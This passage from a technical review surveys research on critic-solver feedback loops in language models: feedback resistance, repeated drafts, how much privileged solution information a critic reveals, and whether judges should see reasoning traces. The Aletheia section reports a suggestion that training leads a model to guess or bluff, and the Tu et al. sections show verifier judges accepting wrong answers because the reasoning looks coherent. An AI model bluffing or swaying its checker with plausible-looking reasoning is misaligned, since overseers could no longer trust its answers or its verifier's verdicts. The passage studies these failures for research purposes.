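Confidence is a plausible explanation, but the paper's account of it is confusing. The abstract of the full paper lists overconfidence among the causes that the experiments ruled out, while the abstract that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues published in the NeurIPS proceedings reports that confidence predicts resistance. The difference seems to come from how they measured confidence. The average probability of the words in the first answer had no consistent relationship with improvement. *Semantic entropy*, which measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning, did predict it:

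H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th distinct answer, estimated from 50 samples. The entropy H is zero when all the samples agree. Feedback corrected almost none of the initial errors at low entropy and 40% to 80% of them at higher entropy.

Part of this relationship may come from how entropy was measured. The solver produced the 50 samples with its previous answer and the feedback in the prompt. If it gives the same wrong answer all 50 times, its entropy is zero and it has also failed to use the feedback. The result may therefore describe this failure more than explain it. Entropy could still be a useful warning sign, since a designer can measure it without knowing the correct answer.

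Other explanations did worse:

- **Familiarity.** On PopQA, the researchers found no consistent link between accuracy gains and the number of Wikipedia page views for the people and things in the question.
- **Complexity.** Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although it started with a lower score (0.9% compared with 2.2%).
- **Uniformly difficult questions.** At least one of the three Llama models failed 29 GPQA questions, but all three failed only two of them. On AIME, all three failed five of 14.

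The small overlap suggests that most of the failed questions were answerable with feedback, because another model answered them. The failures are still partly due to questions being hard for all three models. If the models' GPQA failures were independent, the expected number of questions that all three failed would be about 0.04.

### When a program lists every remaining error

A language model acting as the critic can give wrong advice even when it has the answer key. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a program as the critic. They had 19 models write texts under rules the program could check. After each draft, the program listed every rule the text still broke. Each model had up to eight revisions and stopped at the first draft that met all the rules.

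The study had 480 tasks in each of three families:

- **Exact length.** The text must contain exactly the requested number of words, from 10 to 500, and must keep certain words or phrases. The feedback gives the current and target counts, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases.
- **Lexical.** Required words must appear, in some tasks at a given position or at the end of a given sentence.
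- **Compositional.** The text must have a set number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within length limits.

The table gives the percentage of tasks on which a model had met every rule, for eight of the 19 models. The first four columns of figures are for exact length.

| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 | After 8 | Lexical, after 8 | Compositional, after 8 |
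|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 96.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 90.6 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 25.1 | 77.0 | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 13.4 | 69.3 | 88.1 | 42.9 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 56.5 | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 16.9 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 |
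| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

Averaged over the three families, success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger models did not always score higher. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, slightly more than the 70B version (72.6%) and far more than Qwen3 32B (56.0%). The ranking also changed with the task. Llama 3.1 70B scored 45 points higher than Qwen3.7 Plus on exact length but 22.5 points lower on the lexical tasks.

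The value of extra rounds depended on the kind of error. On exact length, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired about 29% of its unfinished texts in the first revision and about 75% of those still unfinished in the fourth, probably because each revision brings the count closer to the target and leaves a smaller change to make. On the lexical tasks, the repair rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 10% in the first revision to 2% in the fourth. Because the repair rate changed between rounds in both cases, a recursion that holds it constant would be inaccurate for both.

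More rounds would not have helped much with most failures. The researchers continued 144 failed runs up to revision 32, and only 12 succeeded. Another 19 ran out of room in the model's context window. Ten of the 12 successes came from Llama 3.1 8B, which was still improving near the eighth revision.

### Different revisions of the same draft

A low final score could reflect a poor first draft. To test this, Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave different models the same drafts on 240 exact-length tasks. Llama 3.1 8B finished 84.6% of the tasks when starting from Qwen3 14B's drafts, while Qwen3 14B finished 15.8%. Llama finished 85.4% when starting from GLM-4 9B's drafts, while GLM finished 8.3%. Across six comparisons with three larger models, Llama led by 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points. It did better with each of the other models' drafts than with its own (76.2%).

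These leads are too large for the quality of the first draft to explain, but they may partly reflect the test conditions. Each model received its prompts in its own chat format. When the researchers gave Llama the tasks in a plain-text format instead, its success on exact length fell from 79.0% to 47.7%. They also switched off thinking mode in the local models where possible, which may have hurt the Qwen3 models, since these can reason before answering. The order did hold in a smaller check, where Llama beat Gemma 2 9B and Gemma beat Qwen3 14B under three feedback formats and three random seeds.

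To see how models respond to a correction, the researchers asked them to lengthen or shorten fixed texts by 1 to 50 words. A model that followed the feedback exactly would add ten words when the program asked for ten more. The table shows how two models behaved on 48 texts before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a base model to follow requests.

| Model | Edited in the right direction | Ended further from the target | Left the word count unchanged |
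|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 30.7% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.1% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.1% | 47.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-tuned | 47.4% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

(Some edits count in two columns, because an edit in the right direction can overshoot by so much that the error grows.)

After tuning, Llama usually acted on the request, while Qwen made fewer harmful edits but left the length unchanged half the time. Larger models were not consistently more accurate. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged for any request between removing 10 words and adding 20. Qwen3 32B tended to remove too many words and add too few.

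The models' average responses were similar on a separate set of texts, so these habits are real, but they explain only some of the final results. Gemma 2 9B's typical edits were close to the requested size, yet it finished only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks. The curves were also poor predictors of behaviour in full revision runs. Using a separate curve for each model reduced the average prediction error by 11% compared with one curve for all models, but predicting no change was more accurate for six of the nine models.

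The feedback seems to reach the models that fail to act on it. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state just before it began to write. For both tuned models, the classifier correctly identified whether the draft was too long or too short 88% of the time. This information was therefore about as clear in Qwen's internal state as in Llama's, although Qwen's edits went in the right direction only about half as often. The program's message includes the direction, so the classifier may be detecting a copy of the message that the model never uses when it writes.

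### Repeated drafts and the solver's own history

Most failed runs produced the same draft more than once, character for character. This happened in 85% of the failures on exact length, 79% of those on the lexical tasks and 90% of those on the compositional tasks. On exact length, 55% of the failures ended with three identical drafts in a row. The local models, which produced most of the failures, always chose the most probable next token, which makes exact repetition more likely than it would be with random sampling.

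Repetition also predicts a lower chance of success. Jiang, Liu and colleagues studied exact-length runs still unfinished after four revisions, adjusting for the size of the remaining error and the course of the run so far. They estimated that the odds of later success for a run made up entirely of repeats were about 5% of those for a run with none. This is a correlation, so forcing a model to write something new may not improve its chances.

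Models repeat failed attempts partly because the prompt contains the attempt, which they can copy. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured this in six small models that call software tools. All six became more likely to write exactly the same call again once the failed call and its error message were in the transcript. The call's log-probability rose by an average of 17.38 nats, which multiplies its probability by about 35 million, from a starting point near zero. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of the items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect remained when a neutral message replaced the error message, so the call itself mattered much more than the feedback about it.

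If the record of failed attempts encourages copying, deleting it might help. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested this on exact-length runs that had started to repeat, 83 by Llama 3.1 8B and 120 by GLM-4 9B. They continued each run twice from the same draft and program report, once with the earlier dialogue and once without it. Deleting the dialogue raised the chance that the next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. The final success rate rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM. The evidence for Llama's gain is borderline (p = 0.064 on an exact test).

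Results on the other task families were mixed. The researchers tested 868 repeated drafts by Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 14B and Falcon-H1 7B. Deleting the dialogue changed the chance of a new draft by between −60.6 and +36.0 points, depending on the model and task. Some of the negative results occurred because, when a model repeats its very first draft, deleting the dialogue recreates the prompt that led to the repetition. In 199 of 209 such cases, the model produced the same text again. Excluding these cases changed the effect for Qwen3 14B on sentence-length tasks from −31.7 to +13.0 points. Final success changed by between −1.4 and +6.2 points, except in one combination of model and task with only 11 drafts.

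Deleting part of the history helps the model escape a loop, but less than deleting all of it. In a pilot with 60 repeated drafts by GLM-4 9B, the next draft was new in 10% of cases with the full history, 25% with the last two exchanges, 52% with the last one and 67% with none. Final success never exceeded 5%, so escaping a loop is evidently much easier than meeting all the rules.

This may also explain some of the resistance in *Feedback Friction*, where the solver's prompt always contained every earlier wrong answer. The study had no condition without that history, so it cannot show how much the solvers were copying. On multiple-choice questions, deleting the history would also remove the solver's only record of which options are already ruled out.

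### Do the strongest models still resist correct feedback?

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 met every rule on about 99% or more of the tasks in each family, even though their first drafts scored below 8% on exact length. So at least some language models can use correct feedback. The near-perfect scores of some models in RefineBench's guided condition also support this.

No solver appears in both *Feedback Friction* and *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, and their tasks require different work from the solver, so the two papers don't establish that resistance to feedback was a weakness of older models. A message that a text is four words too long specifies the correction completely, and thousands of different edits would satisfy it. A message that the boundary of a region runs at an angle is just as correct, but the solver must still work out the region and its area. Recent models can also fail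 on rule-bound tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did in *CCTU* despite detailed feedback.

Stronger models seem to make better use of specific complaints about ordinary answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions with and without feedback about a flaw in the response. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, a large model resolved the problem in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. Feedback therefore let the large model resolve about 63% of the problems it would otherwise have missed, compared with 36% for the small one. The paper concludes that small models benefit far more, which is true if the gains are measured in percentage points.

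The near-perfect scores on writing tasks show that failures on hard reasoning problems don't come from a general inability to act on correct feedback over several rounds. They don't show how often a current model would fail because it cannot carry out the corrected step, rather than because it resists the feedback. Giving the same hint to a solver that has not yet attempted the problem could separate these two causes. If the new solver succeeds where the original keeps failing, the original's earlier answers are getting in the way. If both fail, the problem is too hard even with the hint.

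## How much of what the critic knows should it tell the solver?

A critic that knows the correct answer can tell the solver anything from the word "wrong" to a complete solution. More detail usually makes the next draft more likely to be right, but it leaves less for the solver to work out. This trade-off matters more to developers who want to measure what the solver can do, or to train it on its own corrected work. Users who only want the right answer have little reason to care, since the system could give them the answer it already has.

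### One mistake, seven kinds of feedback

Suppose a jacket costs 80 dollars after a 20% discount, and the solver must find the original price. The solver calculates that 20% of 80 is 16, adds this to 80 and answers 96 dollars. The correct answer is 100 dollars. The table shows what the same informed critic could write at each level of detail.

| Level | Feedback | What the solver still has to do |
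|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The answer is wrong. | Everything, though it can now rule out 96 |
| Score | The answer is 4 dollars off. | Choose between 92 and 100 |
| Location | The error is in "20% of 80 is 16". | Work out what is wrong with this step and find another method |
| Explanation | The discount was 20% of the original price, not of the sale price. | Set up and solve the right equation |
| Hint | What percentage of the original price is 80 dollars? | Answer the question and see how to use it |
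| Corrected step | 80 dollars is 80% of the original price, so divide 80 by 0.8. | One division |
| Full solution | 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100, so the jacket cost 100 dollars. | Copy the answer |

Only the last row contains the answer, but the row before it also leaks the answer in practice, because a solver that still misunderstands the problem can divide 80 by 0.8 and be marked correct. Masking the final number, as *Feedback Friction* did, doesn't prevent this.

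The score also reveals more than its position in the table suggests. Taking 20% off 92 dollars gives 73.60, while taking it off 100 gives 80, so the solver can find the answer by testing two numbers. How much a message reveals depends on how many answers remain possible. On a yes-or-no question, even a verdict of "right" or "wrong" reveals the answer. In the AIME competition, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, ten verdicts of "wrong" rule out at most ten of the thousand possibilities.

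### More detail gives the critic more to get wrong

When a critic lacks ground truth, every detail it adds to its verdict is another claim that may be false. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate critics are at four levels of detail. The critics checked translations of mathematical statements from English into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A translation can follow all of Lean's rules and still state the wrong theorem. In one example, the English statement is about the product of the functions f and g, but the Lean version has f + g.

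Without seeing a reference translation, the critic gave a verdict on each translation, chose one of 28 error types, quoted the faulty passage and wrote a correction. The table shows how often the critics were right on 7,030 test statements, 1,779 of which had no error.

| Critic | Verdict | Type of error | Location | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalRx-8B, trained for the task | 83.2% | 64.4% | 75.0% | 72.9% |
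| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 44.8% | 73.9% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 79.1% | 37.6% | 65.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, without the training | 73.9% | 16.5% | 39.8% | 45.8% |

The scores in the verdict column make the weaker critics look better than they are, because a critic that rejected every translation would be right 74.7% of the time. Naming the type of error was the hardest task for all four critics, partly because the 28 types overlap and the critic has to use priority rules to choose between them. A wrong label may therefore still point to a real fault.

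The three stronger critics have similar scores for locating errors and correcting them. Once a critic has found "f + g" in a theorem about a product, the correction is obvious. On tasks like this, a critic that reveals the location but not the correction withholds very little. In the jacket problem, by contrast, the solver could know which step was wrong and still not know what to do instead.

The trained critic's advantage may not carry over to naturally occurring errors. Claude Sonnet 4 created the errors in the training and test data by altering correct translations. On a separate set of natural errors, FormalRx-8B gave the right verdict 70.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% for GPT-5-mini. That set had no labels for the other three levels, so it can't be used to test the detailed diagnoses.

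### When a score gives no direction

Even a perfectly accurate score may not help the solver revise. Aguilar Martín (2026) tested this in a preregistered study, *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* For each of 150 computer science papers from 2021 or 2022, GPT-4o read the abstract, proposed the paper that should come next, and revised its proposal twice. Aguilar Martín also collected later papers that cited each source paper, all published after the model's training data ended.

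An embedding model, which converts texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together, compared each proposal with its source and with the later papers. GPT-4o revised under four conditions:

- **Outcome score.** It received one number, the proposal's similarity to the nearest real later paper, and an instruction to get closer.
- **Distance feedback.** A rule told it to move further from the source, keep a clearer link to it, or stay at the same distance.
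- **Written review.** A second GPT-4o call, which had not seen the later papers, criticised the proposal.
- **No information.** The prompt only asked for an improved version.

| Feedback | Similarity to the source paper | Similarity to the nearest later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | 0.761 → 0.729 | 0.677 → 0.666 |
| Distance feedback | 0.766 → 0.679 | 0.677 → 0.636 |
| Written review | 0.766 → 0.703 | 0.679 → 0.647 |
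| No information | 0.766 → 0.722 | 0.677 → 0.662 |

With the outcome score, proposals moved slightly away from the later papers, about as much as they did with no information. Aguilar Martín had predicted that the score would bring them closer.

Real later papers were further from their source than the proposals were, with a median similarity of 0.620. The other two kinds of feedback appear to move proposals in that direction, but much of the movement comes from revision itself. Revision with no information, the fourth condition, produced about half the movement seen with distance feedback and over two thirds of that seen with the written review. Without that condition, all of the movement would have looked like an effect of the feedback. The remaining effect was real, since it appeared again with 150 new source papers.

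The solver can't tell from a similarity score of 0.67 which part of a proposal to change. To find out, it would have to compare the scores of several drafts, but here it saw only one score per revision. Including the earlier scores in the prompt did not solve the problem, perhaps because the solver had so little to compare with only two revisions.

Scores worked somewhat better in another of the study's experiments, where newer models wrote 12 candidate texts over four rounds and saw their best score so far. The texts moved measurably towards their targets in three of four sets of reachable targets. When the targets were unlike any real text, the feedback didn't move the texts closer, and the final text's small advantage came from keeping the best-scoring candidate. A score can therefore help in choosing among drafts even when it doesn't help the solver write a better one.

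In a final condition, Aguilar Martín revealed the title of one real later paper. Compared with uninformed revision, this raised the proposals' similarity to that paper by 0.227, but moved them by only 0.032 in the direction that the other later papers shared. GPT-4o's proposals mostly moved towards the example it was shown, a mild form of answer leakage. These results measure similarity, not quality, and only 3.9% of the later papers continued the source's work, according to two labelling models.

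### K2-Horizon's private advisor

A critic that gives the solver a title leaks content, while one that gives only a score leaks little but provides no content. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a critic designed as a middle course, which has the solution but may use it only to decide where the solver should look. It is used mainly in coding tasks, where solvers often submit too early, after fixing the most visible fault and running a narrow test.

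1. **The solver drafts an action.** It might propose to edit a file, run a command or submit its work.
2. **The system decides whether to review it.** The critic, which the report calls an advisor, reviews every attempt to submit. It can also review every k-th turn. Reviews stop once the advisor has used up its allowance of interventions.
3. **The advisor examines the draft in private.** It is a separate language model, and it sees the task, the solver's history, the reference solution, the hidden tests and private notes. It records a diagnosis and a plan that the solver never sees, then accepts the draft, confirms that the work is ready to submit, or asks for a revision.
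4. **The advisor writes a cue.** Every factual claim in the cue must have support in the task, the repository or the terminal output that the solver can already see. The advisor may not quote or paraphrase a hidden test, reveal an expected output or give the solution.
5. **The solver revises.** The system places the cue at the start of the solver's next block of reasoning, worded as the solver's own thought and ending on an open question. If work remains, the system also removes the option to submit, so the solver has to do something else first.
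6. **The system saves only the revised action.** The rejected draft and the private review never enter the solver's history. Automatic checks and judge models later search the record for leaks.

(Some solvers don't allow text to be inserted into their reasoning. They receive a fixed, general instruction to check their work.)

Suppose a hidden test shows that a program crashes on an empty list. The advisor can't mention the test. But if the task says the program must accept any list, and the terminal shows runs only on non-empty lists, the cue can point out that gap. The solver still has to try an empty list, see the crash and fix it.

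This rule controls what the advisor states in a cue, but not why it chose that cue. A solver may have left dozens of things unchecked, and the advisor uses the hidden tests to pick the one that matters. The advisor also gives the solver a verdict when it blocks or approves a submission. An approval can protect a correct program from further edits, much as oracle stopping does.

### How much would unadvised reruns have gained?

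The solver attempted 168,990 tasks without help and solved 91,466, or 54.1%. Rerunning the 77,524 failures with the advisor solved another 31,954, which raised the total to 73.0%. The *K2-Horizon* report notes that these figures count tasks solved at least once and do not compare success rates under matched conditions. A matched comparison would also need a second attempt without the advisor.

It is possible to calculate the most that such an attempt could have added. Let p be the solver's chance of completing a particular task in one attempt, and m the average of p over all tasks. If the two attempts are independent, the share of tasks solved at least once is

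1 − E[(1 − p)²] ≤ 1 − (1 − m)²

where E is the average over tasks. The two sides are equal when every task is equally hard. With m at 54.1%, the upper limit is 78.9%, which is above the advised result. The overall figures therefore can't rule out that plain reruns would have done just as well.

That limit is unrealistic, because tasks differ in difficulty. If the tasks' chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a rerun would solve a third of the failures and bring the total to about 69%. If the solver were certain to succeed or certain to fail on nearly every task, a rerun would add almost nothing.

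The limit is more informative for individual categories. On one set of synthetic terminal tasks, the solver's score rose from 30.5% to 66.9%. If each failed task was rerun only once, plain reruns could have raised the score to at most 51.7%, so the advisor contributed at least 15 percentage points. On science and mathematics tasks, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 90.1%, which reruns alone could easily explain.

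### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

The advised runs in *K2-Horizon* serve as training data, so a leaked solution would teach the model to rely on information it won't have later. The same risk arises in *self-distillation*, where a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra material, such as a worked solution. The solver first answers the question unaided. The informed copy then goes through that answer token by token and calculates how likely each token would be given the extra material. The training signal for a token is

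log P(token, with the extra material) − log P(token, without it)

Training makes the token more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. After training, the solver answers from the question alone. The extra material serves as feedback, and its level of detail affects what the solver learns.

#### Feedback that follows the solver's own steps

A reference solution can be a poor guide to someone else's attempt, even when that attempt is correct. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics with three kinds of signal. The first was ordinary reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong rewards. The second came from an informed copy that saw a reference solution. The third came from an informed copy that saw a larger model's critique, which repeated the solver's correct steps verbatim and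 rewrote the faulty ones with as few changes as possible.

| Training signal | Average accuracy | Majority vote over 12 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Step-aligned critique | 35.8% | 56.7% |

In the published examples, the reference solution lowered the probability of nearly every token in a correct answer, because the two differed in wording and method. The aligned critique raised the probability of the correct steps and sharply lowered the probability of the text after the error. Writing only "This step is correct" did not have this effect, because the informed copy gave the solver's words a higher probability only when they were in its context.

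The critic saw the reference solution too, so the experiment is better evidence about how to present privileged information than about whether to withhold it. The evidence is also weak, because the test set had only 30 problems and Kara and Ersoy used those same problems to choose the best checkpoint for each measure. The 13-point lead in majority voting is a difference of four problems.

#### Answers, solutions and outlines

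In *H2SD*, Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of information more widely. Their method treats successful and failed attempts differently, and on failures it trains the solver towards a copy of itself that has privileged information. They compared four kinds of privileged information and kept the rest of the method the same. The table shows accuracy on three types of puzzle for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

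| What the copy saw after a failure | Sudoku | Calcudoku | Arrow Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 19.3% | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| A program's list of errors | 19.5% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| The correct final answer | 20.9% | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| Another correct attempt by the solver | 46.4% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| A worked solution by a stronger model | 62.5% | 44.0% | 24.2% |

Cai and colleagues call the last item a "hint", but it contains the main reasoning steps and the final answer. The answer alone did little better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which reached 21.5%, 40.0% and 15.7% on the three puzzles. A completed Sudoku grid shows which numbers are right but gives little guidance on how to deduce them. The hint's reasoning also came from a stronger model, Kimi-K2.6, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of that model's reasoning from the benefit of greater detail.

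If the reasoning steps are what matter, it should be possible to leave out the final answer. In *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the full solution with a structured outline that omits the final answer. The outline gives the starting facts, the goal, the constraints and a sequence of steps, each with the conditions it needs and the result it produces. Average accuracy on three competition mathematics tests was 1.8 to 2.6 points higher with the outline than with the full solution across three model sizes, and 1.5 to 2.0 points higher than with the best competing method at each size.

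These gains are small, and the researchers selected checkpoints by their test scores. The outline also keeps most of the solution's content in a new format, so the result doesn't support withholding the method. It does suggest that the final answer isn't needed in training, at least when the solver is already fairly capable.

#### Does the solution account for the gains?

An informed copy may also teach the solver something unrelated to the solution. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested this with three Qwen3 models of up to eight billion parameters. They first checked whether the copy could use a solution. On problems that the models had failed in all 12 attempts, access to the solution raised the copy's accuracy from 0–3% to 41–64%. A solution to a different problem made almost no difference.

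Many of these successes relied heavily on the supplied text. Judges found that 33.3% of the improved answers closely reproduced the solution and only 45.7% contained a self-contained derivation, compared with 87.5% on an easier set of problems. These figures describe the copy's answers, not those of the solver it trained, but they show that answer leakage is worse on the harder problems, where the model most needs help.

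Having the solution did not make the copy good at finding mistakes either. It recognised the error in at most 25.5% of partial answers that contained one. Yet when it continued from such partial answers, it reached a valid answer in 74.5% to 88.5% of attempts, compared with 48.5% to 66% without the solution.

Qiu and Agarwal then trained solvers with and without the solution in the copy's prompt. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long block of thinking, and the largest gains came when the copy used thinking and the solver did not. In that setting, hiding the solution from the copy improved the trained solver's accuracy by 15.2 points at four billion parameters and 8.6 points at eight billion. At 1.7 billion, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The solver apparently learned to answer directly in cases where the model had previously needed thinking.

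Kara and Ersoy used the same pairing but did not test a copy that saw only the problem. Some of their 16-point lead over right-or-wrong rewards may therefore come from the thinking mode. Their comparison of the aligned critique with the reference solution avoids this confound because both conditions used the pairing.

A supplied solution can still help if training discounts the part of the signal that comes from the solution alone. When the solver and the copy both used thinking, a copy without the solution was identical to the solver at the start, so the solver could learn nothing from it. A copy with the solution eventually left the solver 1.9 to 3.6 points worse than before training. A modified method that applies the discount left it 0.7 to 1.9 points better.

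### When withholding helps

Withholding information preserves the solver's reasoning only if the solver can supply what is missing. In the jacket problem, a solver that can reason correctly about percentages but took 20% of the wrong price may need only the location of the error. A solver that treats a 20% increase as cancelling a 20% discount will probably repeat its answer if given only that location, because its reasoning on that point is wrong.

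A critic can't always tell these cases apart in advance, but it can respond to what the solver does next. It could begin by pointing out where the error is, explain the error if the solver repeats it, and give the corrected step only as a last resort. *K2-Horizon* uses a more restrained version of this idea. Each time the solver misses a gap, however often that happens, the advisor must find a new angle in the visible evidence. That restriction makes sense for producing training data, where a failed run uses up only compute, but it would be a poor rule for an assistant whose user is waiting for working code.

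For training, the evidence suggests that hiding the final answer matters more than hiding the method, and that corrections should stay close to the solver's own attempt. On hard problems, even this may produce imitation. Developers can check for that by testing the trained solver on new problems without help, and by comparing it with one trained the same way but without the privileged information.

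When the goal is only a correct answer and the critic's information is reliable, the system should give the solver the solution directly, because withholding it only adds rounds in which the solver can fail. A limited comment has an advantage when the critic may be wrong, because the solver can still work through the problem itself and reject bad advice.

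## Should the critic see the solver's reasoning and conversation?

Every critic needs the draft, and nearly all need the task. A designer can also give the critic the solver's reasoning trace, or the conversation in which the user and the solver agreed what to produce. A long argument for a wrong answer may persuade the critic to accept it, but the same text may also contain the faulty step or a requirement that the draft ignores.

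A single trace can illustrate both arguments. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3 8B was asked when Toyota first came to the United States and answered 1958, though the reference answer is 1957. Its reasoning mentioned that some sources might give 1957 for the first import, but chose 1958 as the commonly accepted year. A careless critic would take this reasoning as confirmation of 1958, while a careful one would notice that it contains the correct year.

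### Aletheia: checking the solution without the thinking

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent. A generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it in ordinary language, and a reviser corrects it. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a preset number of attempts.

The design came from an observation about the underlying model, a version of Gemini Deep Think. When the team separated the model's final output from its thinking tokens (its reasoning trace) and added well-chosen prompts, the model recognised flaws it had missed while writing. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model may miss these flaws at first because training encourages it to guess or bluff, or because a long trace lends misleading support to a wrong solution, making it look more probable.

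These explanations call for different fixes. If the problem is bluffing, a separate request to look for flaws might be enough, even with the trace in view, but if the trace itself misleads the model, the designer has to remove it. Aletheia combines a separate verification step, new prompts and the removal of the trace, and the paper has no test of removing the trace while keeping everything else the same.

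Human experts gave the full Aletheia system 95.1% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 problems of roughly Olympiad difficulty. Deep Think with the same base model scored lower at every amount of compute the team tried, including larger amounts than Aletheia used. Extra compute is therefore unlikely to explain Aletheia's lead, although the team could not control Aletheia's compute precisely.

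Aletheia also often reports that it failed to solve a problem. It returned solutions to 29 of the 30 Olympiad problems and averaged 98.3% on those. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. Feng and colleagues found the failure reports useful in their research because mathematicians had fewer wrong proofs to read. A verifier can therefore be useful for rejecting drafts even when the reviser can't repair them.

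### How a reasoning trace changes the verdict

Tu and colleagues directly tested the effect of showing the solver's reasoning. Ten models judged whether answers were right, first from the question and answer alone and then with the reasoning as well. The test used 500 questions from each of two factual and two mathematical datasets.

The table shows results for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which the solver, Qwen3 8B, was right 23.2% of the time. The first two columns of figures correspond to the rate s in the earlier recursion, and the last two to f. The rates can be calculated from the figures that the paper reports as shares of all answers.

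| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, answer only | Wrong answers rejected, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 14% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 26% | 6% | 6% |
| GLM-4-Z1 32B | 81% | 43% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% |

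Seeing the reasoning trace made the weaker judges more lenient. Qwen3 8B accepted 86% of the wrong answers when it saw the trace, so a loop that relied on its verdict would usually have stopped at the first draft. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught many more errors with the trace, but they also rejected more right answers, perhaps because a right answer can follow from reasoning that contains a mistake.

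Claude's change was worthwhile on these questions because most of the answers were wrong, but it would be less worthwhile with a stronger solver. With the retry rates from the earlier worked example (R = 25% and D = 20%), the accuracy limit is about 90% using Claude's rates without the trace and about 72% using its rates with the trace.

Seeing the solver's reasoning can make a judge accept more wrong answers even as its overall agreement with the correct verdicts rises. On GSM8K, where 94% of the answers were right, Qwen3 8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning, but a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94.0%. Qwen3 8B rejected 18 of the 30 wrong answers without the reasoning and only four with it.

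Even the strong judges had trouble with reasoning traces by DeepSeek-V3.1, a strong solver. All the judges accepted more answers after reading them. Tu and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. This fits the earlier finding that critics miss more of a strong solver's errors, so results from weak solvers may understate the risk of showing traces to the critic.

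### Do critics follow the argument or its appearance?

Tu and colleagues tested what the judges were responding to by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, into the reasoning. When the statements came at the start, the share of answers accepted fell from 91.0% to 61.0% for Qwen3 8B and from 48.6% to 18.4% for GPT-4o. Inserting the same kind of statements at the end lowered acceptance only to 86.0% for Qwen3 8B and 39.2% for GPT-4o.

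The insertions did not affect whether the answer was right. The judges therefore relied partly on how coherent the text looked, especially near the beginning. False statements also lowered acceptance for almost all the judges, but adding more had no consistent effect.

*C2-Faith* (2026) found a related pattern when OpenAI's o4-mini judged individual reasoning steps. When the model wrongly accepted an altered step, its explanation tended to use phrases such as "directly follows". When it caught the alteration, it usually pointed to a contradiction or a claim that didn't follow. It caught errors more easily in steps with concrete mathematical content than in steps made up of procedural phrases such as "let" and "substitute".

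Another experiment by Tu and colleagues separates the effect of the trace from the effect of the session. They asked three Qwen3 models to judge their own answers immediately after writing them, and compared this with the usual set-up, in which the same model acted as a separate judge. The table shows the share of answers each model accepted.

| Model | Immediately after answering | Separate judge, with reasoning | Separate judge, answer only |
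|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 61.4% | 61.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.5% | 70.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.5% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

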